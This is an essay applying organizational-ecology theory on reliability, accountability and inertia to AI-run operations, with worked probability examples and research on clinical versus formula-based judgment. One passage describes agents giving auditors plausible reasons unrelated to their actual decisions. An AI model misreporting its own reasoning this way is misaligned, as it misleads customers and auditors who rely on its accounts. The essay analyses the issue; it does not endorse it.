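# Whether AI-run operations would meet the reliability and reproducibility that organizational selection rewards

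## The claim that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations

Organizational ecology is the branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations, such as all the day care centers in a city. Its researchers count foundings and failures and try to explain why some kinds of organization multiply while others disappear. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, give the field's classical tenet that existing organizations are under strong inertial pressure, so a population changes mainly because some members fail and new ones appear. Ecologists call this process selection and, like natural selection, it happens without anyone planning it.

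In their 1984 paper "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change," published in the *American Sociological Review*, Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection favors organizations that perform reliably, can account for what they did, and reproduce their own structure from day to day. They had organizations of people in mind. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to work toward a goal over many steps. Anyone with access to an agent's written instructions can copy them in minutes, which seems to help an organization reproduce its structure. But agents also make mistakes that trained employees rarely make. Whether the 1984 argument predicts that AI-run operations will spread or die out depends on how its steps relate to one another.

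### What a permanent organization offers

Hannan and Freeman ask what permanent organizations offer over ad hoc groups that would justify their expense. A homeowner can hire a carpenter, a plumber and an electrician to build one house, and the group dissolves when the house is finished. A building firm does the same work but also has to pay for an office, managers and bookkeepers, even in months when it has nothing to build.

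Economists have often explained why organizations exist by their efficiency, since a standing firm saves the cost of finding partners and negotiating a new agreement for every job. Hannan and Freeman argue that in an uncertain world, members, investors and clients may care more about reliability than efficiency, and may pay a high price to be certain that a product of some minimum quality will be available when they need it. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) illustrates this preference with Eastern Airlines' shuttle service. Eastern guaranteed every shuttle passenger a seat, so it had to keep reserve aircraft. On June 12, 1961, it brought out an aircraft for one passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. The airline lost money on that flight, but the publicity more than made up for the loss.

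Reliability has a narrower meaning in this argument than in everyday speech, and depends on the variance of performance, including its timing, rather than the average level. Suppose one online shop always pays refunds in exactly four days, while a second pays 19 refunds out of 20 in one day and the twentieth in 21 days. The second shop averages two days, but its variance is 19 squared days and the first shop's is zero, so the first is more reliable on Hannan and Freeman's definition. The definition also includes a minimum quality, without which a shop that refused every refund would count as perfectly reliable.

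They claim that organizations' output varies less than that of ad hoc groups in two senses. The first is cross-sectional, meaning that an outcome picked at random from a population of organizations varies less than one picked at random from a population of other producers. Someone who walks into an unfamiliar bank, for example, has a fair idea of what will happen there. The second is temporal, meaning that the quality and timing of what a producer delivers vary less over time if that producer is an organization. Low variance in the first sense doesn't guarantee low variance in the second, since a thousand shops could have exactly the same long-run record while each was unpredictable from day to day.

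The other advantage Hannan and Freeman name is accountability, the capacity to document how the organization used its resources and to reconstruct the decisions, rules and actions behind a particular outcome. They add that an organization need not tell the truth, to its members or to the public, about where the money went or how a disaster happened. It must only be able to argue, without contradicting itself, that appropriate rules and procedures existed. Kelly and Amburgey use medicine as an example. We want a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and a full recovery may matter less than the provider's ability to show that its doctors followed them. An organization with good results can therefore fail this standard, as a clinic would if most of its patients got well but it did not know how its doctors had treated them.

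### Who does the testing

Members, investors and clients test an organization's reliability and accountability because they hold the resources it needs. Prospective employees want assurance that they will not waste their time and that the organization manages careers rationally. Investors want evidence that managers handle their money properly. Clients can take their business elsewhere. Hannan and Freeman expect the tests of accountability to be especially severe while founders are still gathering resources, and again when resources contract, because people who tolerate waste in good years stop doing so when budgets fall. Testing also continues between these periods. An organization that fails at any point risks losing the commitment of members and clients and its access to new resources, which makes unreliable organizations more likely to die.

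The pressure is not equally strong everywhere. Hannan and Freeman list four conditions under which demands for accountability are most intense:

- the organization makes symbolic products or products loaded with information, such as education;
- its work carries substantial risk, as medical care does;
- it typically has long-term relations with its employees or clients;
- its purposes are highly political.

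They expect their argument to hold best for these kinds of organizations, though they also think the pressure is general and growing. The list is useful for thinking about AI because it separates cases that discussions of "automation" tend to group together. A shop that sells phone cases to strangers does not clearly meet any of the four conditions. A public hospital plausibly meets all of them, so on this theory an AI system that could not account for its decisions would be a much greater liability there.

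### From reliability to inertia

Hannan and Freeman set out their theory as numbered assumptions and theorems, which makes it easier to check than most sociology. The first three assumptions, in plain words, are these:

- **Assumption 1.** In modern societies, selection favors organizations with high reliability and high accountability.
- **Assumption 2.** Reliability and accountability require a highly reproducible structure. The organization must have very nearly the same roles, lines of authority and channels of communication today as it had yesterday.
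- **Assumption 3.** High reproducibility generates strong pressure against change.

They infer from these premises that selection favors organizations whose structures have high inertia (Theorem 1). A structure has high inertia when the organization reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes, so the same pace of change can make a company inert in a turbulent market and flexible in a quiet one.

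Assumption 3 rests on reasoning about people. Organizations reproduce their structure in two main ways. Their members come to take the structure for granted, and they build up standardized routines, which are patterns of activity that the organization can carry out repeatedly (an idea Hannan and Freeman share with the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter). Both are more dependable than having members meet every morning and decide to recreate yesterday's structure, though that is possible in principle. Both also create resistance to change. In their restatement, Kelly and Amburgey write that members try to preserve a status quo that protects their interests. Inertia is therefore a by-product of the features that make an organization dependable, and is not itself rewarded.

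The theorem joins three links: survivors are reliable, reliable organizations are reproducible, and reproducible organizations are inert. The argument has a gap because "require" makes reproducibility necessary for reliability but not sufficient. A firm could faithfully reproduce a bad structure every day and deliver erratic work with it. Selection would not favor that firm, even though it would be inert.

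Logicians at Amsterdam noticed the problem when they translated the theory into formal logic. Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues (1994), in *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology*, used first-order logic, the standard language for statements about objects and their properties. Kamps (2000), in *A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building*, later ran their premises through a program that searches for consequences. Kamps reports that the original justification of Theorem 1 is unsound and that the repair is to make the links run both ways. In the repaired version, organizations with higher reproducibility also have higher reliability and accountability, and organizations with higher inertia also have higher reproducibility. The proof can then start from inertia. If neither of two organizations is reorganizing, the more inert one is more reproducible, so it is more reliable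 and accountable and therefore more likely to survive.

With this repair, inertia, reproducibility and reliability always rise and fall together, which, as Kamps notes, the original text did not intend. The program also derived that organizations with higher reproducibility have a higher chance of survival, a theorem that Hannan and Freeman had not listed. This theorem would support the view that copyable routines will help AI-run operations survive, but it depends on the added premise that reproducibility brings reliability.

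A more modest reading avoids the extra premise. If only inert organizations can be reliable, then removing the unreliable ones removes every organization that is not inert, along with some that are. The survivors as a group become more inert, even though inertia does not guarantee that any one organization survives. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, state their later theorem at this group level, claiming that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. On the modest reading, reproducibility is more a requirement for survival than something selection rewards.

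Assumption 4 is that reproducibility rises steadily with age. Singh and Lumsden explain that this happens because members learn their roles and coordinate better, while outsiders come to accept the organization and build ties with it. Older organizations should therefore fail less often, a pattern ecologists call the liability of newness.

Hannan and Freeman also assume that attempts to reorganize lower an organization's reliability, and they infer that such attempts raise death rates. The danger lies in changing what they call core features, which are an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. An established company that replaces a department with AI agents is changing its technology and, quite likely, its forms of authority. By this reasoning, it runs a risk that a company founded around agents does not, even if both end up with identical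 operations. The evidence for this part of the theory is mixed, though. Kelly and Amburgey studied US airlines between 1962 and 1985 and found no relation between changes of this sort and an airline's chances of survival.

### When an operation counts as AI-run

An AI-run operation is a work process in which an AI system makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Many arrangements fall between advice and fully unattended action, and engineers have been grading them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later and better-known example.

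*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, which the ARC framework adopts. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's remaining role.

To see the differences, suppose an online shop receives 200 refund requests a day. Within 30 days, its policy grants a full refund for unused goods and a partial refund for opened goods. After that it grants nothing, with some room for exceptions. Handling a request means reading the customer's message, checking the order, applying the policy, paying or refusing, and explaining the decision.

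| Level | Role of the person | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs all the agent's actions | A clerk decides every case and asks the AI to find the order or draft a reply |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | The clerk keeps the disputed cases, gives the agent the simple ones to prepare, and can edit or take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant: offers expertise and preferences when the agent asks | The agent works through the queue and asks the clerk what to do about, say, a regular customer who is two days late |
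| 4 | Approver: gives a green light in specified risky cases | The agent pays refunds of up to $100 by itself and needs the clerk's approval above that |
| 5 | Observer: monitors | The agent settles every request while the clerk watches the record of what it does |

The desk is plainly AI-run at level 5. At level 4 it is AI-run for every refund below the limit, which in most shops would be nearly all of them. Level 3 is borderline and depends on whether the agent pays customers between consultations. Levels 1 and 2, as the table describes them, fall outside the definition. However, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. If a second agent approves the large refunds, no person does, so the desk is still AI-run.

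Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may need approval before every action, and a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends heavily on its tools. Giving the refund agent access to the payment system increases its agency, whereas removing the clerk's approval increases its autonomy.

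This independence matters for a theory of selection. Two shops can rent the same model, connect it to the same payment system and still operate at different levels of autonomy. If customers and lenders then leave one shop and stay with the other, they are selecting on the degree of autonomy, and their choice may have little to do with AI as such. AI could become common across the population of organizations while hardly any of them let it run unattended. Accountability is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Feng and colleagues recommend the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work, partly because a lack of user involvement can easily raise questions of accountability and have legal consequences.

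### Two opposed predictions

One reason to expect selection to favor AI-run operations is that their routines can be easier to preserve, copy and record. At a refund desk staffed by people, some of the routine is in a manual, but much of it is in the clerks' heads, and part of it is lost when they quit. An AI agent's routine consists of a model, a set of instructions and some software settings. The shop can keep all of these fixed from day to day, and a second shop can install a copy the same afternoon. The shop can also store every step the agent takes, which gives it a more complete record than most managers have of a clerk's work.

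If that is right, Assumption 4 applies less strongly. A shop that opened last week could have the internal reproducibility that Hannan and Freeman expected only of an old one. It would still lack the acceptance and outside ties that come with age, so the liability of newness would shrink but not disappear.

Assumption 3 may weaken as well. An instruction file, unlike a clerk, has no job or habits to protect. The owner can reproduce it exactly for a year and then rewrite it in an hour. Such an operation could have the reproducibility that reliable performance requires without the resistance to change that usually comes with it. Selection might then favor AI-run operations under Assumptions 1 and 2, even though Theorem 1, the paper's most famous conclusion, did not describe them.

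The opposite case starts from how agents fail. An agent with fixed instructions may pay one customer and refuse another on the same facts. It may handle a complicated complaint sensibly and then misread a date that any clerk would read correctly. Very occasionally, it may make a mistake that costs far more than a refund desk is worth. When a customer or an auditor asks why it refused, the agent can give a reason that sounds proper but had nothing to do with the decision. These failures look like high variance and poor accountability, and by Assumption 1 selection should remove operations that have both.

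Both sides can accept Assumption 1, but they differ over the link from reproducibility to reliability, which Péli and colleagues had to add. In an organization of people the link is at least plausible, since a stable structure gives members time to practice and to correct each other. Copying software has no such effect by itself. It can make shops closely alike without making any of them reliable over time. If an agent decides one request in 50 wrongly, more or less at random, then a thousand shops that install it will have the same error rate, and customers of each shop will still be unable to tell which request will go wrong.

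Accountability is harder to judge because of Hannan and Freeman's remark about truth. If an organization needs only a consistent argument that proper rules existed, a shop could perhaps satisfy its auditors with its written policy and the agent's plausible reasons, whether or not those reasons explain what the agent did. Human organizations have survived on such accounts. But the shop may also hold a complete record of the agent's actions, and an auditor who asks for it can check the reasons against it.

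## Theoretical objections: when low variance helps an organization survive

Hannan and Freeman assumed, rather than derived, that selection favors reliable organizations, and both predictions about AI-run operations rest on this assumption. It is true of only some organizations, and simple probability shows roughly which ones.

### Staying above a minimum

Suppose a firm closes as soon as its performance in any one year falls below zero. Performance could be profit, or anything else of which the firm needs a minimum. Suppose also that performance follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that one year's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of closing in a given year then depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the firm's mean and zero. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

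| Firm | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of closing in a year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 79% |
| Variable | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 18% |
| Steady, with losses | −1 | 0.5 | 98% | practically none |
| Variable, with losses | −1 | 1.5 | 75% | about one in a million |

The variable firm in the second row earns 50% more than the steady firm in an average year, but it is far more likely to fail within ten years because its mean is only one standard deviation above zero, while the steady firm's is two. The variable firm would need a mean of 3 to be equally safe.

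The ranking reverses for the two firms that lose money in an average year. The variable firm has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving a year, while the steady firm has only about a 1 in 44 chance because it almost never does much better than its poor average. Neither lasts long if nothing changes, so variance helps here only if a lucky year leads to a lasting improvement. For example, a restaurant on a bad street might use the money from one good summer to move.

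Hannan and Freeman could reply that their definition of reliability already includes a minimum quality, so a consistently bad producer does not count as reliable. This answers the objection about the quality of an organization's output, but it does not cover a firm that always delivers acceptable goods on time and loses a little money on each one.

The arithmetic also depends on a single bad year being fatal. Suppose instead that each firm saves its profits, covers losses from savings, and closes only when the savings run out. If the variable firm starts with savings of 3, or two years' average profit, its chance of going broke is below 2%. (Insurance mathematicians use the bound e^(−2ms/v), where m is the mean, s the starting savings and v the variance, which here gives e^(−4).) The steady firm is safer still, but few owners would give up a third of their average profit to remove a risk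 that small. Low variance is therefore worth most where an organization cannot use savings or loans to survive a bad period. For example, an airline that loses its operating license cannot recover by borrowing, as it can after a poor winter.

This calculation also concerns variance in a firm's accounts, whereas Hannan and Freeman were thinking of the variance that clients experience. Clients can experience a lot of variance even when the accounts vary little. For example, the refund desk that handles 200 requests a day and decides one in 50 wrongly makes about 120 mistakes in a 30-day month. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is only about 11, so even a bad month rarely brings more than 145. The owner can budget for that almost as a fixed expense. Whether the shop survives depends on how many customers leave over the mistakes, which can't be calculated this way. Mistakes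 also don't average out when one cause produces many of them together, as when someone loads the wrong price list and every refund that day is wrong.

### Coming first among many

If a firm only has to stay above a fixed performance threshold, its rivals' performance does not matter. In markets where access to resources depends on relative performance, however, variance can be an advantage.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, calculated how large the advantage is. In his model, a single organization competes for first place against N identical rivals, and each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. If all the distributions are the same, each organization has a 1/(N + 1) chance of coming first. March asked which combinations of mean and variance would give the single organization a better chance than that.

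Against a single rival, the organization with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever its variance. Against two or more rivals, higher variance also helps, and enough of it can make up for a lower mean. Variance matters more as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit of infinitely many rivals the mean is irrelevant.

The firms in the first two rows of the table show how fast this happens. Against one copy of the steady firm, the variable firm wins about 62% of the time. Against 49 copies, it comes first about 34% of the time, compared with 2% if all 50 firms had an equal chance. If the variable firm's mean is cut to 0.5, half that of its rivals, it loses to a single steady firm more often than not, but it still comes first against 49 of them about one time in seven. The best of 49 steady firms is rarely much better than the rest, so the variable firm needs only one very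 good draw to beat them all.

The variable firm also needs only one very bad draw to finish last, and with its original mean of 1.5 it does so about one time in seven. March makes the general point that variability helps an organization competing for a high position and hurts one trying to avoid a low position.

It matters whether selection works more by eliminating the worst or by rewarding the best. Hannan and Freeman describe elimination, and a city that closes its two worst-performing schools every year selects this way. But populations also change because some members grow and founders copy them. If one music app takes most of the listeners and the next ten founders imitate it, the population will come to resemble a firm that took a large risk and was lucky. Many firms that took the same risk will have disappeared, so a researcher who counts deaths will conclude, also correctly, that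 variance was harmful.

March applied the result to learning. Knowledge usually makes performance more reliable, because standardized work takes a more predictable amount of time and produces more uniform quality. If it does this by removing only the worst results, the organization is less likely to come last and no less likely to come first. If it also removes the best results, the chance of coming first can fall even though the average has risen. He thought computer-based information systems often had this second effect, because more data and more detailed analysis would improve the consistency of decisions faster than their quality.

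A firm in a crowded market may give up reliability on purpose. Organizations can partly choose their own variance, by taking on riskier projects or by running several independent projects instead of a single coordinated one. March notes that as competitors multiply, working harder to raise average performance becomes less attractive relative to taking more risk.

### What the logicians found

The 1984 paper states its first assumption without a model, so its readers had none of this arithmetic. Putting the theory into formal logic makes the problem easier to see. In Kamps's version, which takes its premises from Péli and colleagues, Assumption 1 is that for any two organizations at any two times, the one with higher reliability and accountability has the higher chance of survival. There is no condition about average performance, the number of competitors or the kind of market. If reliability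 simply means low variance, the two loss-making firms in the table are a counterexample.

The formula also treats reliability and accountability as a single quantity, so the formal theory cannot describe a clinic that gets steady results but keeps no records. Hannan and Freeman had given separate reasons for each, and the two would not obviously rise and fall together.

Besides the gap in the proof of Theorem 1, Kamps's program found a less abstract problem. The theory assumes that larger organizations of the same class are more inert, and it implies that an organization becomes more inert as it ages, provided it does not reorganize. If a shop loses a third of its staff over five years without reorganizing, it should become less inert because it is smaller, but more inert because it is older. Both cannot be true, so the theory implies that organizations never shrink except by reorganizing,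 though real ones plainly do. Kamps concluded that the theory covers fewer cases than its authors expected.

*Back to inertia* (Péli, Pólos and Hannan, 2000) returned to the theory six years after the first formalization. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) describes both formalizations as translations of a fixed text. They helped to establish that the theory's main arguments were sound and filled gaps in them, but did little to move the theory forward. Work of this kind can establish what follows from the reliability premise, but not that the premise is true.

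The 2003 paper therefore starts again and explains the danger of reorganizing without appealing to reliability. It describes an organization as a group of units, some of which set binding rules for others. When one unit changes its rules, a subordinate unit may be in violation of them. It must then adjust, and its adjustment may disrupt the units below it, causing a cascade of changes.

The expected size of a cascade depends on who has authority over whom. Suppose a head office sets rules for the sales and accounts departments, and any change has a 50% chance of causing a violation in each unit directly below. A change at head office then causes one violation on average. If sales also sets rules for accounts, the average rises to 1.25, because a change can now reach accounts through sales as well (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Hannan and his co-authors define intricacy as the expected number of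 violations, averaged over all the units where a change might begin, and viscosity as the typical time a unit needs to correct a violation. Multiplying the two gives the expected total time the organization spends reorganizing after a change that starts in a random unit.

Three postulates then connect reorganizing to death:

1. A unit is more likely to miss an opportunity while it is reorganizing.
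2. An organization that misses more opportunities gains resources more slowly.
3. An organization with fewer resources is more likely to die.

It follows that change is more dangerous in an intricate, viscous organization, and that the risk of death rises for as long as the reorganization lasts. The 1984 paper had to assume the second result. Neither proof refers to the variance of performance or to anyone's ability to account for what the organization did.

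The later theorem about rising median inertia builds on this account, so it does not seem to need the reliability premise either. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, an earlier version of that work, add that selection favors inertia more strongly where people are less able to foresee the consequences of change. Managers who cannot see how their units depend on each other underestimate how long a reorganization will take, and start some they should not have. In the 2004 version, selection for inertia is likewise stronger in organizations whose design is intricate and opaque.

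In the original theory, inert organizations survive because inertia comes with reliability, so any study in which they outlived flexible ones seemed to show that selection rewards both. On the newer account, they survive because they avoid the losses that come with changing, so such a study is little evidence that selection rewards reliability. The newer account also implies that an organization gains little from inertia if it has good foresight and can reorganize quickly and with little loss. This is one reason to ask whether AI can make routines reproducible without making them hard to change.

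### Steady results from varied work

Other critics accept that reliable organizations do better but deny that reliability comes from doing the same thing every day. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld made this argument in 1999 in "Organizing for High Reliability." They drew on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where a serious mistake can kill many people but serious accidents are rare. Researchers call these high-reliability organizations.

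They object to equating reliability with repetition because conditions do not repeat. A routine that is safe on a calm day may be dangerous in a crosswind. People in a high-reliability organization vary their actions as conditions change, and the outcome stays the same. The way they look for trouble and make sense of it also stays constant. They pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch the work as it happens, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions.

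Moshe Farjoun's 2010 article "Beyond Dualism" generalizes the point by separating the means an organization uses from the outcomes it gets. Varied means can produce a stable outcome, as when a hospital ward keeps its death rate low by treating each patient differently. Stable means can also produce change, as when a laboratory makes a discovery by following the same strict procedure for years. Farjoun therefore rejects organization theorists' tendency to treat stability and change as opposites, where more of one means less of the other.

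March's 1991 paper contains a second model that gives this objection some mathematical support, though he built it for another purpose. An organization has 50 members and a shared "code" of official beliefs about 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code shifts toward the beliefs of members who are right about more of the facts than it is. March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period to represent a changing world.

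If nobody ever leaves, the code improves at first. But the members' beliefs and the code eventually converge, and no differing beliefs remain from which the code can learn. As the facts keep changing, the code's accuracy falls to the level of chance. March ran the model again with 10% of members leaving each period and newcomers with random beliefs replacing them. The code then stayed moderately accurate indefinitely. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs differed from the code and some happened to be right about facts that had changed.

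In this model, an organization that reproduced itself perfectly would eventually become unreliable. The model overstates the danger because nobody in it can observe the world directly, whereas customers will tell a real shop that its price list is out of date. Still, the model identifies a firm's need for a source of information outside its routine, in addition to a stable routine.

The best defense of Hannan and Freeman is that an organization can reproduce its structure without repeating the same actions. An aircraft carrier's crew may handle every landing a little differently while the same officer has the authority to wave an aircraft off, and new sailors learn that arrangement as soon as they come aboard. High-reliability organizations train and drill a great deal, so they may well be more reproducible in this sense than most organizations.

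I can't read the 1999 paper as an attack on the first assumption. Its examples arguably support that assumption, since few people would fly if air traffic control produced erratic results. The objection applies to the second assumption, that reliability requires a reproducible structure. If the reply is right, the second assumption still holds, but an organization must reproduce both its written procedures and its capacity to notice when they do not fit.

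### Failing without closing

Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker's 1989 book *Permanently Failing Organizations* challenges a different step in the argument, the assumption that organizations die when they perform poorly. Many perform badly for years and stay open. Meyer and Zucker explain this by a conflict of interest. Owners want good performance, while employees, suppliers, local politicians and some customers depend on the organization's existence and may care much less about how well it does. These interests don't conflict while the organization prospers. When performance falls, the owners may wish to close it, but the others now have a strong motive to keep it going. If they have enough power, it stays open despite performing badly.

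For example, a factory in a small town may miss its deliveries every other month and still keep the support of groups that don't think it is reliable. The town will lobby for a subsidy, the union will accept lower wages, and the bank that holds the mortgage may prefer late payments to an empty building.

Selection, however, requires only that unreliable organizations die more often than reliable ones, grow less, or attract fewer imitators. Outside support lowers the threshold for survival without removing it. If supporters will cover losses of up to 1.5 for the variable firm in the table, its chance of closing in a given year falls from 16% to 2.3%, and its chance of surviving ten years rises from 18% to 79%. With the same support, the steady firm would almost never close. It is still more likely to survive than the variable firm, but an observer would have to watch a large population for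 a long time to notice the difference.

This reply is weaker where support goes mainly to the organizations that need it most. If the town rescues the erratic factory but not the steady one, the difference in death rates could disappear or reverse. Support also tends to go to organizations with many dependents. A firm with 900 employees in one town has many people who will fight to save it, while a firm with four employees and rented servers has very few. The pressure that Hannan and Freeman describe should therefore be strongest on organizations with the fewest dependents.

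### Where the premise holds

Besides the threshold and the number of rivals, how quickly an organization's surroundings change also matters. In a 2002 study of firms from a wide range of industries, the sociologist Jesper Sørensen compared how much financial performance varied in firms with strong and weak corporate cultures. A culture is strong if people throughout the firm share its norms and hold them firmly, which helps the organization reproduce its behavior. Firms with strong cultures had less variable performance in relatively stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones.

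Sørensen's result concerns whether reproducible behavior makes a firm reliable, not whether reliability helps it survive. It suggests that the effect of reproducible behavior on reliability depends on conditions outside the firm. His explanation is that strong-culture firms are good at making small improvements to what they already do but have trouble when conditions require something else. This fits March's model, in which an organization loses accuracy because its members agree too closely.

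Steady organizations can outperform flexible ones even in a changing environment. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) separates the direction, size and frequency of environmental change, and reports that frequent changes of direction undermine the value of exploration. A retailer that rebuilds its stores for luxury shoppers may finish just as its customers start looking for bargains. If they change their minds again a year later, a competitor that never rebuilt will have saved the cost of doing so twice. Flexibility helps most when the environment changes enough to make old routines wrong and then remains stable long enough for new ones to be useful.

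Firms may also be able to combine consistency with adaptability. Kotrba et al. (2012) studied how the consistency of a firm's culture interacts with other traits, including adaptability. Firms that were both consistent and adaptable did well on sales growth and on the ratio of market value to book value, which partly reflects what investors expect of the future. For return on assets, a measure of current profit, the interaction was negative. These results are averages for firms that existed at the time, so they don't directly measure survival, but they are hard to reconcile with any general rule that more consistency is better.

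The premise is most plausible for organizations such as a dialysis clinic. Its ordinary performance is well above the minimum. Patients come three times a week and will notice a missed session. One serious failure can close the clinic, and no loan would reopen it, while being the best in the country on a particular day gains it almost nothing. Medical practice changes slowly enough for the staff to keep up. A small record label is nearly the opposite. Most of its releases lose money, it competes with thousands of others for a few places at the top, and a single hit can pay for ten years of failures, so a label that made every record equally acceptable would probably go out of business.

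Many organizations do some work that can benefit from high variance and some that needs low variance. A drug company's research laboratory can survive on one extraordinary result in a decade, while its factory may lose permission to operate after one contaminated batch.

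## Experiments comparing human judgment with fixed rules

A dialysis clinic or a drug factory needs low variance, but that alone is not an argument against letting AI make its decisions, because people's decisions vary too. Since the 1950s, psychologists have given the same cases to professionals and to simple formulas to see which did better.

### Clinical and actuarial judgment

In clinical judgment, a person looks at the facts of a case and forms an overall view. In actuarial judgment, a fixed formula combines the facts, and anyone who applies it gets the same answer. A parole board uses clinical judgment when it reads a prisoner's file, interviews him and discusses whether he will reoffend. If the board instead adds points for each earlier conviction, subtracts points for age and releases everyone below a certain total, it is using actuarial judgment. People can still supply some of the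 formula's inputs, such as a guard's rating of the prisoner's behavior.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared professionals' judgment with statistical formulas. He found about 20 studies that had used both to predict the same kind of outcome, such as success in training or a return to prison. The formula did about as well as the professionals or better in all but one study, and a later correction of that study's statistics removed the exception.

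In their 2000 meta-analysis, "Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction," William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing professionals' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the professionals did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals had no clear advantage, and professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview data. Grove and Meehl had already concluded from 136 studies that formulas are almost never less accurate than professionals, in "Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures."

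An advantage of 10% is modest, and in many of the studies the two methods were about equally accurate. But a formula costs almost nothing to apply, so a company might reasonably prefer it even when it is no more accurate.

### Why a formula can beat the person it imitates

A formula fitted to real outcomes may outperform human judges because it contains better information about which facts matter. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, removed that advantage. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients based on the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights, so they reflected only the psychologist's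 judgments.

The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the predictions | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | .44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Formula imitating that average | .33 |
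| Formula imitating one psychologist (typical) | .31 |
| One psychologist (typical) | .28 |

The typical psychologist did slightly worse than his own imitation. Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they don't apply their own policy the same way every time. The argument has four steps:

1. A psychologist's rating is the sum of a policy and a random slip.
2. The slips have nothing to do with the patients' illnesses, so they add nothing to the tendency of ratings and diagnoses to rise and fall together.
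3. They do make the ratings more spread out. A correlation divides the shared movement by the spread, so the slips lower it.
4. A formula that keeps the policy and drops the slips therefore has a higher correlation, even though the policy itself is no better.

Inconsistency lowers a person's accuracy to the accuracy of the policy they follow multiplied by the square root of the correlation between their repeated judgments of the same cases. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article on inconsistent decisions in companies, reports a correlation of .61 between pathologists' two assessments of the same biopsies. The square root of .61 is .78, so a policy that could reach a correlation of .40 with the truth if applied consistently would reach only .31 when applied by someone as inconsistent as these pathologists.

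A psychologist may correctly notice that two scores mean more together than separately, but a weighted sum that imitates the psychologist cannot express this. Goldberg's equations show that, for the typical psychologist, the imitation's consistency added about .07 and the lost insight subtracted about .05, for a net gain of less than .03.

His data also provide a check on the explanation. When 29 people rate the same patient, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the average rating contains little random error. A formula that imitates the average should therefore improve on it little, if at all, and it did slightly worse.

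Consistency is probably only part of the explanation. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes reported that formulas with random weights did nearly as well on Goldberg's patients as the imitations did, with an average correlation of .30, provided that each score counted in the right direction. Equal weights reached .34. A random formula contains none of a psychologist's skill at weighing one score against another, so that skill seems to have contributed very little. The formulas did well because they counted the relevant scores in the right direction every time.

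### How much professionals disagree

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, whether between people or by one person at different times. A company can measure it with a noise audit, in which several employees judge the same case independently. The audit works even if nobody knows the right answer, because two judgments that are far apart cannot both be close to it.

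One such audit took place at a large insurance company. Its executives wrote detailed descriptions of five typical cases for the underwriters, who set premiums, and five for the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about variation. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two.

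Most of the company's executives had guessed that the difference would be 10% or less. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. If one underwriter quoted $9,500, for example, another might well quote $16,700. The researchers also asked 828 senior executives from various industries what difference they would expect, and their median answer was also 10%.

Experience doesn't seem to make professionals much more consistent. Kahneman and colleagues audited professionals at two financial organizations and found average differences of 48% and 60% between their judgments. Among those with at least five years on the job, the figures were 46% and 62%.

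Public officials' judgments also vary. In a 1981 study that *Noise* describes, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. They all agreed on whether to impose a prison term in only three of the cases. In one fraud case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. In another case, the average was 1.1 years and the longest was 15.

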